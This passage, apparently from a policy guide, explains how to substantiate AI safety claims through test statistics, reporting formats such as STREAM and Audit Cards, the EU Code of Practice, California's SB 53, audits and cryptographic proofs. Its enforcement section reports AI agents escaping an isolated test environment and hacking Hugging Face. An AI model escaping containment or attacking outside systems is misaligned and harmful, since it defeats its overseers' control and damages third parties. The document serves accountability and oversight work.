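| "Our safeguards prevent misuse" | No | The test has no comparison without safeguards and no real attackers |

Testers would need 299 attempts without a harmful answer to support a claim that the rate is below 1%, and 2,995 to support a claim that it is below 0.1%. One harmful answer in the original 50 attempts would raise the upper bound on the rate from about 6% to about 9%.

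The bound also depends on how the testers made and graded the attempts. If they used ten prompts five times each, and the model always responds the same way to the same prompt, they have only ten independent attempts and the bound rises to 26%. If the grader misses a fifth of harmful answers, the bound rises to about 7%. If the testers ran several batches and published only the one with no harmful answers, the calculation doesn't apply. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, warns more generally that analysts of benchmark results may rely on unstated assumptions or fail to quantify uncertainty accurately.

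A test that produces no harmful answers bounds the failure rate only for attempts like those tested. If the test used direct requests, it gives no bound for long conversations in which the user works up to the harmful question. Even a low failure rate per attempt can leave a high risk from a persistent attacker. At 1% per attempt, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

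### From model cards to newer formats

Google researchers proposed model cards in 2019 as short documents with fixed headings, such as "Intended Use" and "Ethical Considerations". The format spread after Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, adopted it. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) found that developers write mainly about capabilities and reliability and neglect subjects such as fairness. System cards later widened the scope from the model to the product around it, because much of the risk depends on how a model connects to data, tools and users. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) credits Meta with formalising that idea.

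Both kinds of card let developers decide how much detail to give about each test. Newer formats specify the detail required, and they differ in what they describe.

| Format | What it describes | Where it applies | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | One model: its uses, performance and ethical issues | Any model | No fixed level of detail for each test |
| STREAM | One test and what the developer concluded from it | Chemical and biological benchmarks | Leaves out red teaming and trials with human users |
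| Audit Cards | The testers, their methods, their access and any outside review | Any kind of AI audit | Readers can't easily verify what auditors disclose |
| Evaluation Cards | Each published score and the documentation behind it | Public benchmark results | Limited to what its data sources contain |

Official bodies have concentrated on how to run tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of voluntary practices in January 2026, with a section on analysing and reporting results. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) for outside testers. Under this guidance, testers who adjust their prompts or scoring rules should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the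 results. They should also compare automated grades with human judgements on a representative sample. The guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results, so a tester could follow all of it and still publish "our safeguards prevent misuse" after 50 attempts that found no failures. The EU Code of Practice goes further than voluntary guidance and sets requirements for the tests its signatories run.

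### STREAM and what developers left out

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat a test relates to, the test's construction and scoring, the methods for drawing out the model's abilities, the model's performance, the baseline, and the interpretation of the results. McCaslin and colleagues developed it in consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies.

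For each criterion, a reviewer awards 1 point for full credit, 0.5 for meeting only the minimum and 0 for anything less. For uncertainty, the minimum is a confidence interval or similar measure, and full credit also requires the number of runs. For the model version, the minimum includes stating whether the testers used the released model. If they used only an earlier one, full credit requires an estimate of how much its abilities differ from the released model's.

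The information has to be in the report itself. A developer that leaves out the human baseline gets no credit for it, even if the benchmark's original paper contains one, because readers should not have to assemble the evidence from several documents. But a developer can withhold sensitive material without losing credit if an independent body, such as a government AI institute, sees it and provides a statement for the report. The Canadian institute also favours openness with narrow exceptions, such as weapons-related datasets and methods for bypassing safeguards, according to a summary by the UK AI Security Institute.

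The criterion most relevant to safety claims is that developers should state what result would have led them to a different conclusion. In one of STREAM's invented examples, a developer decides in advance that a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert troubleshooting skills. A higher score would be minor evidence that it has them, and would call for more tests. Developers should choose such thresholds before they see the results, because otherwise they can pick ones that the model passes. *MERCI Cards* (2026), which proposes a report card for AI in high-stakes fields, includes a case where the developers set no minimum score in advance. Their system averaged 0.92 overall but would have failed two parts of the assessment if each part had required at least 0.80. The card reports the lack of a minimum as a finding.

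Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. STREAM has 28 criteria, but they counted 23 because some are alternatives, such as one set for human graders and another for AI graders. Of the 23, 8 were fully met by at least one report, another 8 were only partly met by any report, and 7 were not met by any. None of the three gave a sample question, full details of how testers drew out the model's abilities, or concrete conditions that would have overturned the conclusions.

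The reporting on individual tests was worse than these totals suggest. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one laboratory test but only 8 of 22 for another. The Claude 4 report met 11 of 23 for its best-documented test, and the Gemini report met 5 of 19 for its own. The developers also omitted different information. All three used versions of the virology test, but only Google gave labelled confidence intervals, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores.

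Google's report compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models and gave no human scores, so readers could see progress but not how dangerous the model's current abilities might be. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The virology comparison is imperfect because the experts took a harder version of the test than Gemini did.

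All three assessors also helped write STREAM, and they accept that reasonable reviewers could disagree with some of their scores. They sent the results to the companies and considered objections before finishing. The companies had written the reports before STREAM existed, and Reed and colleagues chose them because they were unusually detailed for the time. The scores are therefore a poor guide to what developers publish at the end of 2026, but they show that many of the missing details were practical to report, because a competitor had already reported them.

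A STREAM score measures how completely a developer describes a test, not whether the test is good or the model is safe. A developer could earn full marks by completely describing a badly flawed test, and readers could then see the flaws.

### Who ran the test, and on what terms

A report can describe the questions and scoring in full but omit that the testers had three days, no access to the unprotected model, and a contract that let the developer edit their findings. Audit Cards are meant to provide this context. The template covers six features: who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, their access and resources, the integrity of the process (including how the developer chose and paid the auditors), and any independent review. For each, auditors should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. They can put this in a separate card or in a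 section of an existing system card.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on advanced AI systems from 2023 to 2025, giving 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a comprehensive account. The average across all features and principles was 0.86. Reports scored highest on limitations (1.30) and on what the testers evaluated (1.25), and lowest on access and resources (0.35) and integrity (0.15). Only 7 gave any information on access, computing power or time. Of the 20 reports, 12 described the auditors' expertise, but just 3 described their background, such as their record of earlier evaluations.

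Only three reports disclosed anything about how the developer selected the auditors, conflicts of interest or contracts, and even these mostly described the people who supplied human baselines. All three came from developers. The reports from outside testers, including METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI institute, scored zero on integrity. Readers rely on these organisations for an independent view, so failing to disclose the terms they worked under is a serious omission. The scores measure only what each report disclosed, so a zero isn't evidence that the terms were bad. Similarly, a report could get full marks for review by stating that it had no outside review and explaining why.

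None of the 20 stated when its findings would expire. If a developer later fine-tuned a model heavily, connected it to new tools or offered it to a different group of users, readers could not tell whether the old results still applied. An expiry condition can be as short as "These results do not apply after further training or the addition of web access."

Rules at the time gave auditors little reason to disclose more. Staufer and colleagues examined 21 laws, standards and company policies, and found that only 2 required or recommended reporting on auditors' access and resources, while 8 covered the integrity of the process. Their interviews with ten experts suggest that the gaps also arise because testers write mainly for other technical specialists, while policymakers tend to read the reports at a high level.

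### Evaluation Cards

STREAM and Audit Cards depend on someone to fill them in. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, instead built software that collects published results and checks their documentation. In June 2026 the collection covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organisations. (*EvalCards*, despite the name, is a separate format.)

The software first works out exactly what each score measures. For example, it traces a score of 0.994 for GPT-5 on "MATH" to the accuracy that the testing company Artificial Analysis reported on the advanced section of MATH-500, one of several benchmarks in the MATH family. It then produces four signals:

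- **Reproducibility:** does the record include the basic settings that someone would need to run the test again?
- **Completeness:** how much of a 28-field description of the benchmark has someone filled in?
- **Provenance:** did the developer or an outside party report the score, and what risks does the benchmark carry?
- **Comparability:** did different reporters use different settings, or get scores that differ by more than 5%?

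At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, such as the maximum length of the model's answer or its "temperature", which controls how random its answers are. Every record of a test of AI agents lacked the plan and limits of the evaluation. The median benchmark had a completeness score of 10.7%, or three of the 28 fields. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold.

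Some of these gaps may come from the collection method. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching automatically written description, so a low median is partly to be expected. For the 180 pairs that both developers and outsiders had reported, developers' records contained 0.0% of the basic settings, compared with 16.6% for outsiders. The zero could mean that the software missed settings that developers had published elsewhere, perhaps in a long PDF. Reuel and colleagues attribute the gaps to the public record itself. Someone could test this by searching the original documents by hand for a random sample of the empty fields.

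The figures also leave out much of what matters for safety. The reproducibility signal covers only a minimal set of settings, and completeness measures how much documentation exists, regardless of quality. The project's own *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers*, from the EvalEval Coalition, advises officials to write sentences such as "X% of this model's reported results are fully documented" and to include the date of the data. It rules out "This model is the safest" and warns against treating a missing value as a low score.

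### The cost of filling in forms

Every extra field takes time from people who are often testing a model shortly before its release. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that thorough reporting could be hard for small organisations and might take resources from the audit itself. McCaslin and colleagues tried to limit the work with a three-page template, and when they wrote their own examples, they found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria. Even so, applying 28 criteria to a dozen tests is a lot of work.

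Developers may also adopt a format without providing the information it was meant to contain. Model cards are common, yet Sidhpurwala and colleagues report that over half the repositories on Hugging Face have incomplete documentation. Reuel and colleagues argue that forms evaluators must fill in by hand duplicate work already done for model and system cards, and have never spread widely. There is also little evidence yet that the newer formats help readers. *EvalCards* (2025) acknowledges that its usefulness still needs testing, and proposes studies that measure readers' understanding and the effort of reporting. Evaluation Cards got favourable comments from people its creators interviewed, but how people use them has not yet been studied systematically.

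Assembling records automatically answers part of the objection that reporting takes too much work. Evaluation Cards takes test records from common evaluation software, combines them with benchmark descriptions that a language model drafted from published sources, and matches different names for the same model. Evaluators don't have to complete a new form, and a partly filled record is still useful. The drafts could contain errors, so the system that writes them also checks them for factual consistency.

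Testing software could automatically save the model version, prompts, settings, number of attempts and raw scores during a test, which would cover much of STREAM with little effort. The testers have to write down the details that software can't recover later, preferably before they see the scores: who paid them, what the developer refused to show them, why they thought the test matched the threat, and which result would change their conclusion.

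## Supporting a claim of compliance

Nobody could check the claim "We comply with the EU Code of Practice" as it stands, because it combines many smaller claims. The Code's Safety and Security chapter has ten commitments, and the one on Model Reports alone divides into seven measures, most of which contain several duties. If a company met nearly all of these duties but missed one, a reader could not tell from the general claim.

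Readers can mistake a claim of compliance for a claim of safety. A company that reports its test results in full has met a duty to report them, even if the results are alarming. Compliance is evidence of safety only to the extent that following the rule makes a system safer.

### From a rule to a row

A compliance table has one row for each duty, with six entries: the requirement, the claim that the organisation meets it, the evidence, who checked it, the date, and the condition that would make the row invalid.

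Measure 7.3 of the Code requires a Model Report to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant model evaluation. (The full text is online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.) A writer claiming compliance starts by quoting the duty exactly, since a paraphrase can lose a condition. "Each" means that a company with 12 relevant evaluations must provide at least 60 samples. "Random" means that the company can't pick flattering samples, so the evidence has to show how it drew them. "Relevant" calls for a judgement, so the company should list the evaluations it left out and explain why.

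The table shows this row and three others for an invented company. Two of them come from SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models.

| Requirement | Claim | Evidence | Checked by | Date | Ends when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five random samples per relevant evaluation (Code, 7.3) | The report has 60 samples from 12 evaluations | Annex D, the sampling script, and a list of three excluded evaluations with reasons | Internal audit, which ran the script again | 3 June 2026 | The company adds or reruns an evaluation |
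| Conditions under which the risk justification would fail (Code, 7.2) | The report lists six conditions, and a named person monitors each | Section 4 and the monitoring log | An outside assessor, who read Section 4 but not the log | 5 June 2026 | One of the conditions occurs |
| A description and justification of each redaction (SB 53) | The public version explains all nine redactions | The public version and the archived full text | A company lawyer, who compared the two | 8 June 2026 | The company publishes a new version |
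| Compliance with the company's own safety framework (SB 53) | The company followed it for this release, with one exception | Minutes of the release decision and a log of departures | Nobody outside the release team | 8 June 2026 | The framework or the model changes |

The "checked by" column has to describe what the checker did, because "reviewed by an outside assessor" alone would hide that nobody outside the company has seen the monitoring log. An entry such as "nobody" is also useful because it shows a regulator where to look first. The exception in the last row also belongs in the table. Under Measure 1.3 of the Code, companies periodically assess whether they have followed their own frameworks and must record each departure and the reason for it.

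Some duties contain words that a company has to interpret before evidence can show that it complied. The Code's glossary, for example, defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, which can be read in many ways. For such a duty, the row should state which reading the company adopted and why. The Code already requires part of this. A company that relies on a particular "best practice" or "state-of-the-art" method has to keep its justification for the choice and show it to the AI Office on request.

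### Commitment 7 of the EU Code

The Code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. Under Commitment 7, these companies send the AI Office a Model Report before they put a model on the market.

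**Reasons for proceeding (7.2).** The report must explain in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable and include the safety margin. Under the Code, this margin accounts for possible errors in the tests, improvements in the model after testing, and ways people might get round the safeguards. The company must also list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

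Suppose a company argues that its model is too weak at biology to help an amateur make a weapon, because it scored 45% on a test where the danger threshold is 60%. This justification would fail if a new laboratory tool raised the score above the threshold, or if researchers showed that the test understated the model's abilities. Writing these conditions down in advance makes it harder for the company to explain them away later. The conditions serve much the same purpose for a compliance claim as defeaters do in a safety case.

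**Test details (7.3).** The company reports all results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, along with the tasks, scoring, methods for drawing out the model's abilities, and any human baselines. It describes the access and resources that internal and external testers had. It also compares the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. Much of this overlaps with reporting standards such as STREAM, but here the reader is a regulator who can ask for more.

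The random samples let the AI Office see what the model actually wrote, but five are enough to reveal only common faults. If a fraction *f* of all transcripts has some fault, such as a grader marking a harmful answer as a refusal, the chance that at least one of five random samples shows it is:

*1 − (1 − f)⁵*

| Share of transcripts with the fault | Chance that five samples include one |
|---|---|
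| 50% | 97% |
| 20% | 67% |
| 5% | 23% |
| 1% | 5% |

A reviewer would need 59 random samples to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects 5% of transcripts. Five clean samples are therefore weak evidence that an evaluation was sound, and a reviewer who has read only those has reason to read more. The Code allows for this by requiring the company to provide a sufficiently large number of random samples if the AI Office asks.

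**External reports (7.4).** The company includes any available reports from independent evaluators and security reviewers, as far as existing confidentiality duties allow. It has to explain its choice of independent evaluator for its model tests, or justify not using one. An evaluator is independent if it doesn't depend on the company financially, operationally or through management, and reaches its conclusions free of the company's control. Including a report doesn't imply that the company agrees with it, so a Model Report can contain an outside finding that contradicts the company's own.

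**Updates (7.6) and access (7.7).** A company must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that events have materially undermined the report's justification. The Code gives four examples: one of the listed conditions has occurred, the model's abilities or uses have changed materially, the model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or near miss, or new developments have cast doubt on the tests. Each update includes a version number, a date and a log of what changed and why. The AI Office sees the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them.

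| Event | What the company has to do |
|---|---|
| It puts a model on the market | Give the AI Office the Model Report by then. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the full report can follow up to 15 business days later, but an interim one is due without delay |
| It plans a change to the model that undermines the justification | Finish a new risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change |
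| Something else undermines the justification, such as an incident | Update the report within "a reasonable amount of time" |
| Nothing has undermined it, but the model is among the company's most capable | Update the report at least every six months, with exceptions such as an unchanged model |
| It confirms an update | Give the AI Office access within five business days |

The public sees much less of a company's Model Report than the AI Office does. Under Measure 10.2, companies publish a summary only if, and only to the extent that, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and the summary can leave out commercially sensitive material. The AI Office can therefore check a claim such as "Our Model Report meets Commitment 7", but a journalist usually can't. A company could make the claim a little easier to check by publishing the report's date, version number and log of changes.

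### California's SB 53

SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025. The full text is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. The law covers "frontier developers", defined as developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

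Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller developers need only give a website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the model's languages and types of output, its intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps they took under their own safety frameworks. They can put all this in a system card.

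These duties are easier to meet than Commitment 7. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the law as "very light-touch" and notes that it sets no particular standards for the disclosures. A developer that used no outside evaluators would comply by saying so. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement to address opponents' concerns.

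No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their own frameworks, so an inaccurate compliance claim may itself break the law.

The technical definition of "catastrophic risk" narrows the ban. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or expert-level help with a biological weapon. A false claim that a chatbot is good for teenagers' mental health would fall outside this ban, though it might break other laws.

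The ban doesn't apply to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances. Both conditions have to hold, so an executive's sincere belief isn't enough if the company's own test results contradicted it. A dated compliance table would help an honest company because it records what the company knew when it made the statement. It could also count against a company that ignored a row marked "not met".

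A developer may redact published documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for the redaction allows. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years.

**Penalties.** A large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Violations include failing to publish a compliant report, making a banned statement and failing to follow its own framework. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that makes a false statement breaks the law but doesn't face this penalty. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million.

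A large developer has more ways to break the law if its framework makes firm promises than if it is vague. Releasing one untested model would violate "We will test every model for cyber risk before release", but almost nothing would violate "we aim to test models as appropriate". SB 53 only partly counters this, by requiring every framework to address ten subjects. A reader who finds that a company fully complied with its framework should therefore check what the company promised.

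### How the EU and California enforce these rules

On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and it sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. One set covered safety, security, external evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the Office.

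The requests cover the kind of material a compliance table should already contain. Article 91 of the Act lets the European Commission, of which the Office is part, demand documents that show compliance. If the documents are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92. Fines for failings such as deficient safeguards can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

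A company that claims "We reported every incident we found" has to include evidence of how it searches for incidents, because the claim could be true even if it found only half of them. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed similar events during its own tests. On 6 November, the AI Office sent both companies further questions. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible, said that they had filed incident reports but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

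The Act's scope is also in dispute. Some lawyers argue that it covers only models already on the market, not those still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official's reply that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face attack. Until a court decides, a company that claims to comply should say which reading it relies on.

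California's SB 53 left a larger gap. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the OpenAI hack. Most of the law's categories of "critical safety incident" require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale.

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He alleges a public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Bonta alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents were escaping while it assured the public that tests took place under strict controls and constant oversight. He calls the company's safety promises deceptive, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).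 OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI company has identified. The company also said it has since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

These are allegations, and the case has only begun, but it shows that a company can face legal action over broad safety assurances even when no AI-specific law covers the event. "Constant oversight" is a factual claim, and monitoring logs that cover the whole test would be the evidence for it.

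### The White House Accord and advertised claims

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, describes four layers of control. Companies monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an external auditor assesses it too, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports. The companies have since agreed on dates, which Reuters reported:

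- **By 31 December 2026,** each company forms its internal team, hires its external auditor and announces a process for putting internal controls in place.
- **By 31 January 2027,** each has minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies will also aim to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance with the Accord.

The Accord has no legal force, though President Trump called it morally binding. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the Accord sets no penalties, puts no agency in charge, and doesn't name the auditors or specify what they must test. In January, a reader will be able to use an auditor's name and contract date to check whether a company has hired one. The claim "Our controls meet the Accord" will be much harder to check, because each company writes its own standard. Someone assessing that claim should ask for the standard and the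 auditor's instructions and findings.

Advertising claims are subject to an older and stricter rule. In the United States, an advertiser must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before publishing it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, set out this rule in a 1984 policy statement on advertising substantiation. How much evidence counts as reasonable depends on the type of claim and product, the benefits if the claim is true, the consequences if it is false, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts in the field would expect. If an advertisement claims a particular level of support, for example by saying "independent tests show", the advertiser must have at least that much.

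Under this rule, a company must have evidence for a claim before making it. If a company advertises on 1 June that its model "refuses 97% of malware requests" and first runs the test on 10 June, it had no basis for the claim when it made it, even if the result is exactly 97%. The rule usually doesn't cover general boasts such as "the world's most helpful assistant", because nobody could test them. A system card isn't an ordinary advertisement, so whether the rule covers a sentence in one could depend on how the company uses it to sell the product. The safest course is to hold every objective safety claim to the same standard and record the date of the evidence beside the date of publication.

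In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly wants documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The requests also cover some marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. With the marketing and incident records, investigators could compare what a company promised with what it knew at the time. The FTC has not announced that either company broke the law.

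Another US agency, NTIA, which advises the president on telecommunications, had similarly argued in *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) that those who release AI systems should be responsible for proving that the systems perform as claimed.

### When the evidence can't be public

Publishing some kinds of evidence would help attackers or competitors. A company can still support its claim by explaining what it has withheld, showing the evidence to an outside assessor or, in some cases, giving a cryptographic proof. These methods work well together because each leaves different questions unanswered.

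#### Reasoned redaction

A black bar marked "removed for safety" tells readers nothing about how much it hides or whether the conclusion depends on it. A useful redaction note gives the type and length of the missing material, the reason for removing it, the claims that rest on it, and who has seen the full text. For example:

> This version omits two pages because they contain prompts that readers could reuse to bypass the model's biology filter. Claims 4 and 7 depend on these pages. An outside assessor read the full text on 5 June 2026 and reproduced 20 of the 80 results.

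The note lets a reader work out which claims now depend on the assessor's word. SB 53 requires only a description and a justification, but the other details are easy to add.

A company's reason for redacting a passage should also apply to that specific passage. Publishing bypass prompts could endanger the public, but publishing the number of successful bypasses usually wouldn't, so a company that redacts both should have to justify redacting the number separately. Once the reason no longer applies, for instance because the company has fixed the flaw, the redaction is no longer justified.

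#### Third-party assessment

An assessor can see evidence that the public can't, but "independently assessed" can mean anything from a week of reading to months inside a company. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines four levels of assurance, and a compliance table can be more specific by naming the level the assessment reached.

The auditors whom companies hire under the White House Accord will reach one of the lower two levels at best, unless methods have improved a lot since January 2026, when Brundage and colleagues judged the top two not yet feasible. They could still find missing records, untested safeguards and results that don't reproduce. But a company couldn't cite such an audit as proof that it had hidden nothing, since only the top level is meant to rule out serious deception.

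The EU Code protects some outside testing from company control. After releasing a model, a signatory generally has to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to a version with the fewest safeguards. Access to the most capable version includes the model's written reasoning where available. The signatory can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the conditions, which include not misusing user data, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These terms matter because an assessor who needs a company's permission to publish may report only favorable findings.

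#### Cryptographic proof

Cryptography can sometimes show that a stated test produced a stated result without revealing the model or the questions. Suppose a developer wants to prove that its model refused 97% of 400 malware requests. The process has four steps:

1. **Commit.** The developer publishes a *cryptographic commitment* to the model and another to the 400 requests. Each is a short string computed from the data. It reveals nothing useful about the data, but the developer can't later swap in a different model or set of requests without the mismatch showing.
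2. **Run the test.** The model answers the requests, and a fixed program scores the answers.
3. **Generate the proof.** The developer computes a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its private inputs. Here, it shows that the committed model, given the committed requests, produced answers that the program scored at 97%.
4. **Verify.** Anyone with the commitments, the scoring rule and the proof can check the result.

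If another AI model grades the answers, the proof has to cover the grader too. The thesis *Private, Verifiable, and Auditable AI Systems* (2025) develops ways to apply zero-knowledge methods to claims about AI systems. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) extends the approach to the whole pipeline, with commitments to the data and models and a proof for each process that links them.

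The main practical obstacle is the amount of computing that proofs require. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the burden that existing systems place on whoever generates the proof as prohibitive for large models, and proposes lighter methods. It also notes that customers of a cloud service have no guarantee that the intended model produced the answers they receive. A proof about the tested model therefore doesn't show that customers are using that model, unless the developer also ties its live service to the same commitment.

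A simpler method is available now. On the day of a test, the developer publishes a cryptographic commitment to the complete log and gives the log to an assessor in confidence. The assessor can confirm that the log matches the commitment, so the developer can't edit the results afterwards without being detected. This doesn't prove that the log was accurate to begin with, but the assessor can rerun a random sample of entries. If 10% of the entries were false and a rerun always exposed a false entry, rerunning 30 would catch at least one about 96% of the time.

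### When verification misleads

A valid proof can still support a misleading claim. The developer in the example might have chosen 400 easy requests, or run the test on 20 sets and published only the best result. The proof of the 97% figure would be valid in either case. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) examines a related problem: protocols for auditing a private model rest on assumptions that may not hold in a real audit.

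Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) make a broader objection in *Don't Trust the Process*. Like supporters of verification, they worry that companies in a race have reasons to overstate how well their systems perform or how responsibly they act, and that outsiders have little access. Cryptographers and statisticians have responded with ways to verify specific claims under limited access, which requires turning a complex governance problem into something a computer can represent. Paris and colleagues argue that this step relies on shared, unexamined assumptions, and that existing methods contain systematic fallacies as a result. Dishonest developers can exploit the loopholes, and the public ends up trusting a process that doesn't deserve it.

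In the malware example, the public wants to know whether the model helps criminals, but the proof is about a score on 400 hidden requests. A reader who would have doubted the company's word may believe the claim because it comes with a mathematical certificate. A regulator might even accept the certificate instead of access to the model, and would then know less than before.

The loophole is in the choice of test, and the proof at least removes one way to cheat. This is a good reason to use proofs for narrow facts such as which model a developer tested, but it doesn't answer the worry about misplaced trust, which depends on what people do with the result. Paris and colleagues want verification to combine technical and non-technical processes and to draw on several disciplines. In a compliance table, that means treating the proof as evidence for the score alone. The fairness of the test needs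 a separate row, and someone with access and expertise has to check it.

Ordinary disclosure rules can fail in similar ways. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) identified three gaps between the aims and the results of laws that require developers to describe their training data.

A law may specify a disclosure that doesn't serve its purpose. AB 2013, a California law on training data, requires developers to state whether their datasets include copyrighted material. An author who wants to know whether a particular book is included would need some way to query the dataset, and no current policy requires developers to provide one. A developer can therefore comply fully without answering the author's question.

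California's AB 2013 requires developers to disclose information about their training data, but it doesn't assign any agency to make sure that they do so or that what they disclose is true. Enforcement would probably fall under the state's Unfair Competition Law, with civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Honest disclosure can expose a developer to copyright or privacy lawsuits that cost far more, so breaking the disclosure rule may be cheaper. Even if an agency did check the disclosures, many statements about training data are too general to verify from the model alone.

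Shen and colleagues compare this with US food labels, which inspired many proposals for AI transparency. In 1994, the Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of the products it randomly sampled misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later stopped checking labels by random sampling, though they looked just as official as before, and it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels between 1998 and 2008.

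Accurate information may not change anything. Readers may not understand it, or may have no better product to switch to if every developer trains on similar parts of the internet. Companies can also comply in unhelpful ways, such as describing their data as "publicly available online content". When US law required food companies to disclose sesame, more products began to list it as an ingredient, because companies were less likely to face penalties for over-reporting it.

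The three gaps are also useful tests for safety rules. SB 53 has a clear enforcer and larger penalties than AB 2013, but it sets no standards for risk summaries, which leaves a specification gap. The EU Code specifies much more, and the AI Office can demand the evidence, but most of that evidence is not public, which limits the pressure customers and researchers can apply.

Shen and colleagues recommend that lawmakers give each disclosure one clear purpose, require a standard format and avoid demanding information that nobody can verify. They also suggest writing disclosures for journalists, academics and nonprofits, who have the time and skill to interpret them for everyone else. For a compliance table, this means publishing the rows, including those where the company fell short, in a form these readers can search and compare.

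## Deciding how much evidence a recommendation needs

A claim can be true, precise and correctly cited, and still give little reason to follow a document's recommendation. For one advanced stage of lung cancer, randomised trials show that adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy prolongs life by a few months on average, with more side effects. *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013) uses this case to show that a panel of doctors can be sure of a benefit and still recommend the treatment only weakly. Patients differ in which side effects they would accept for a few extra months, and no trial can determine which choice is right for each of them.

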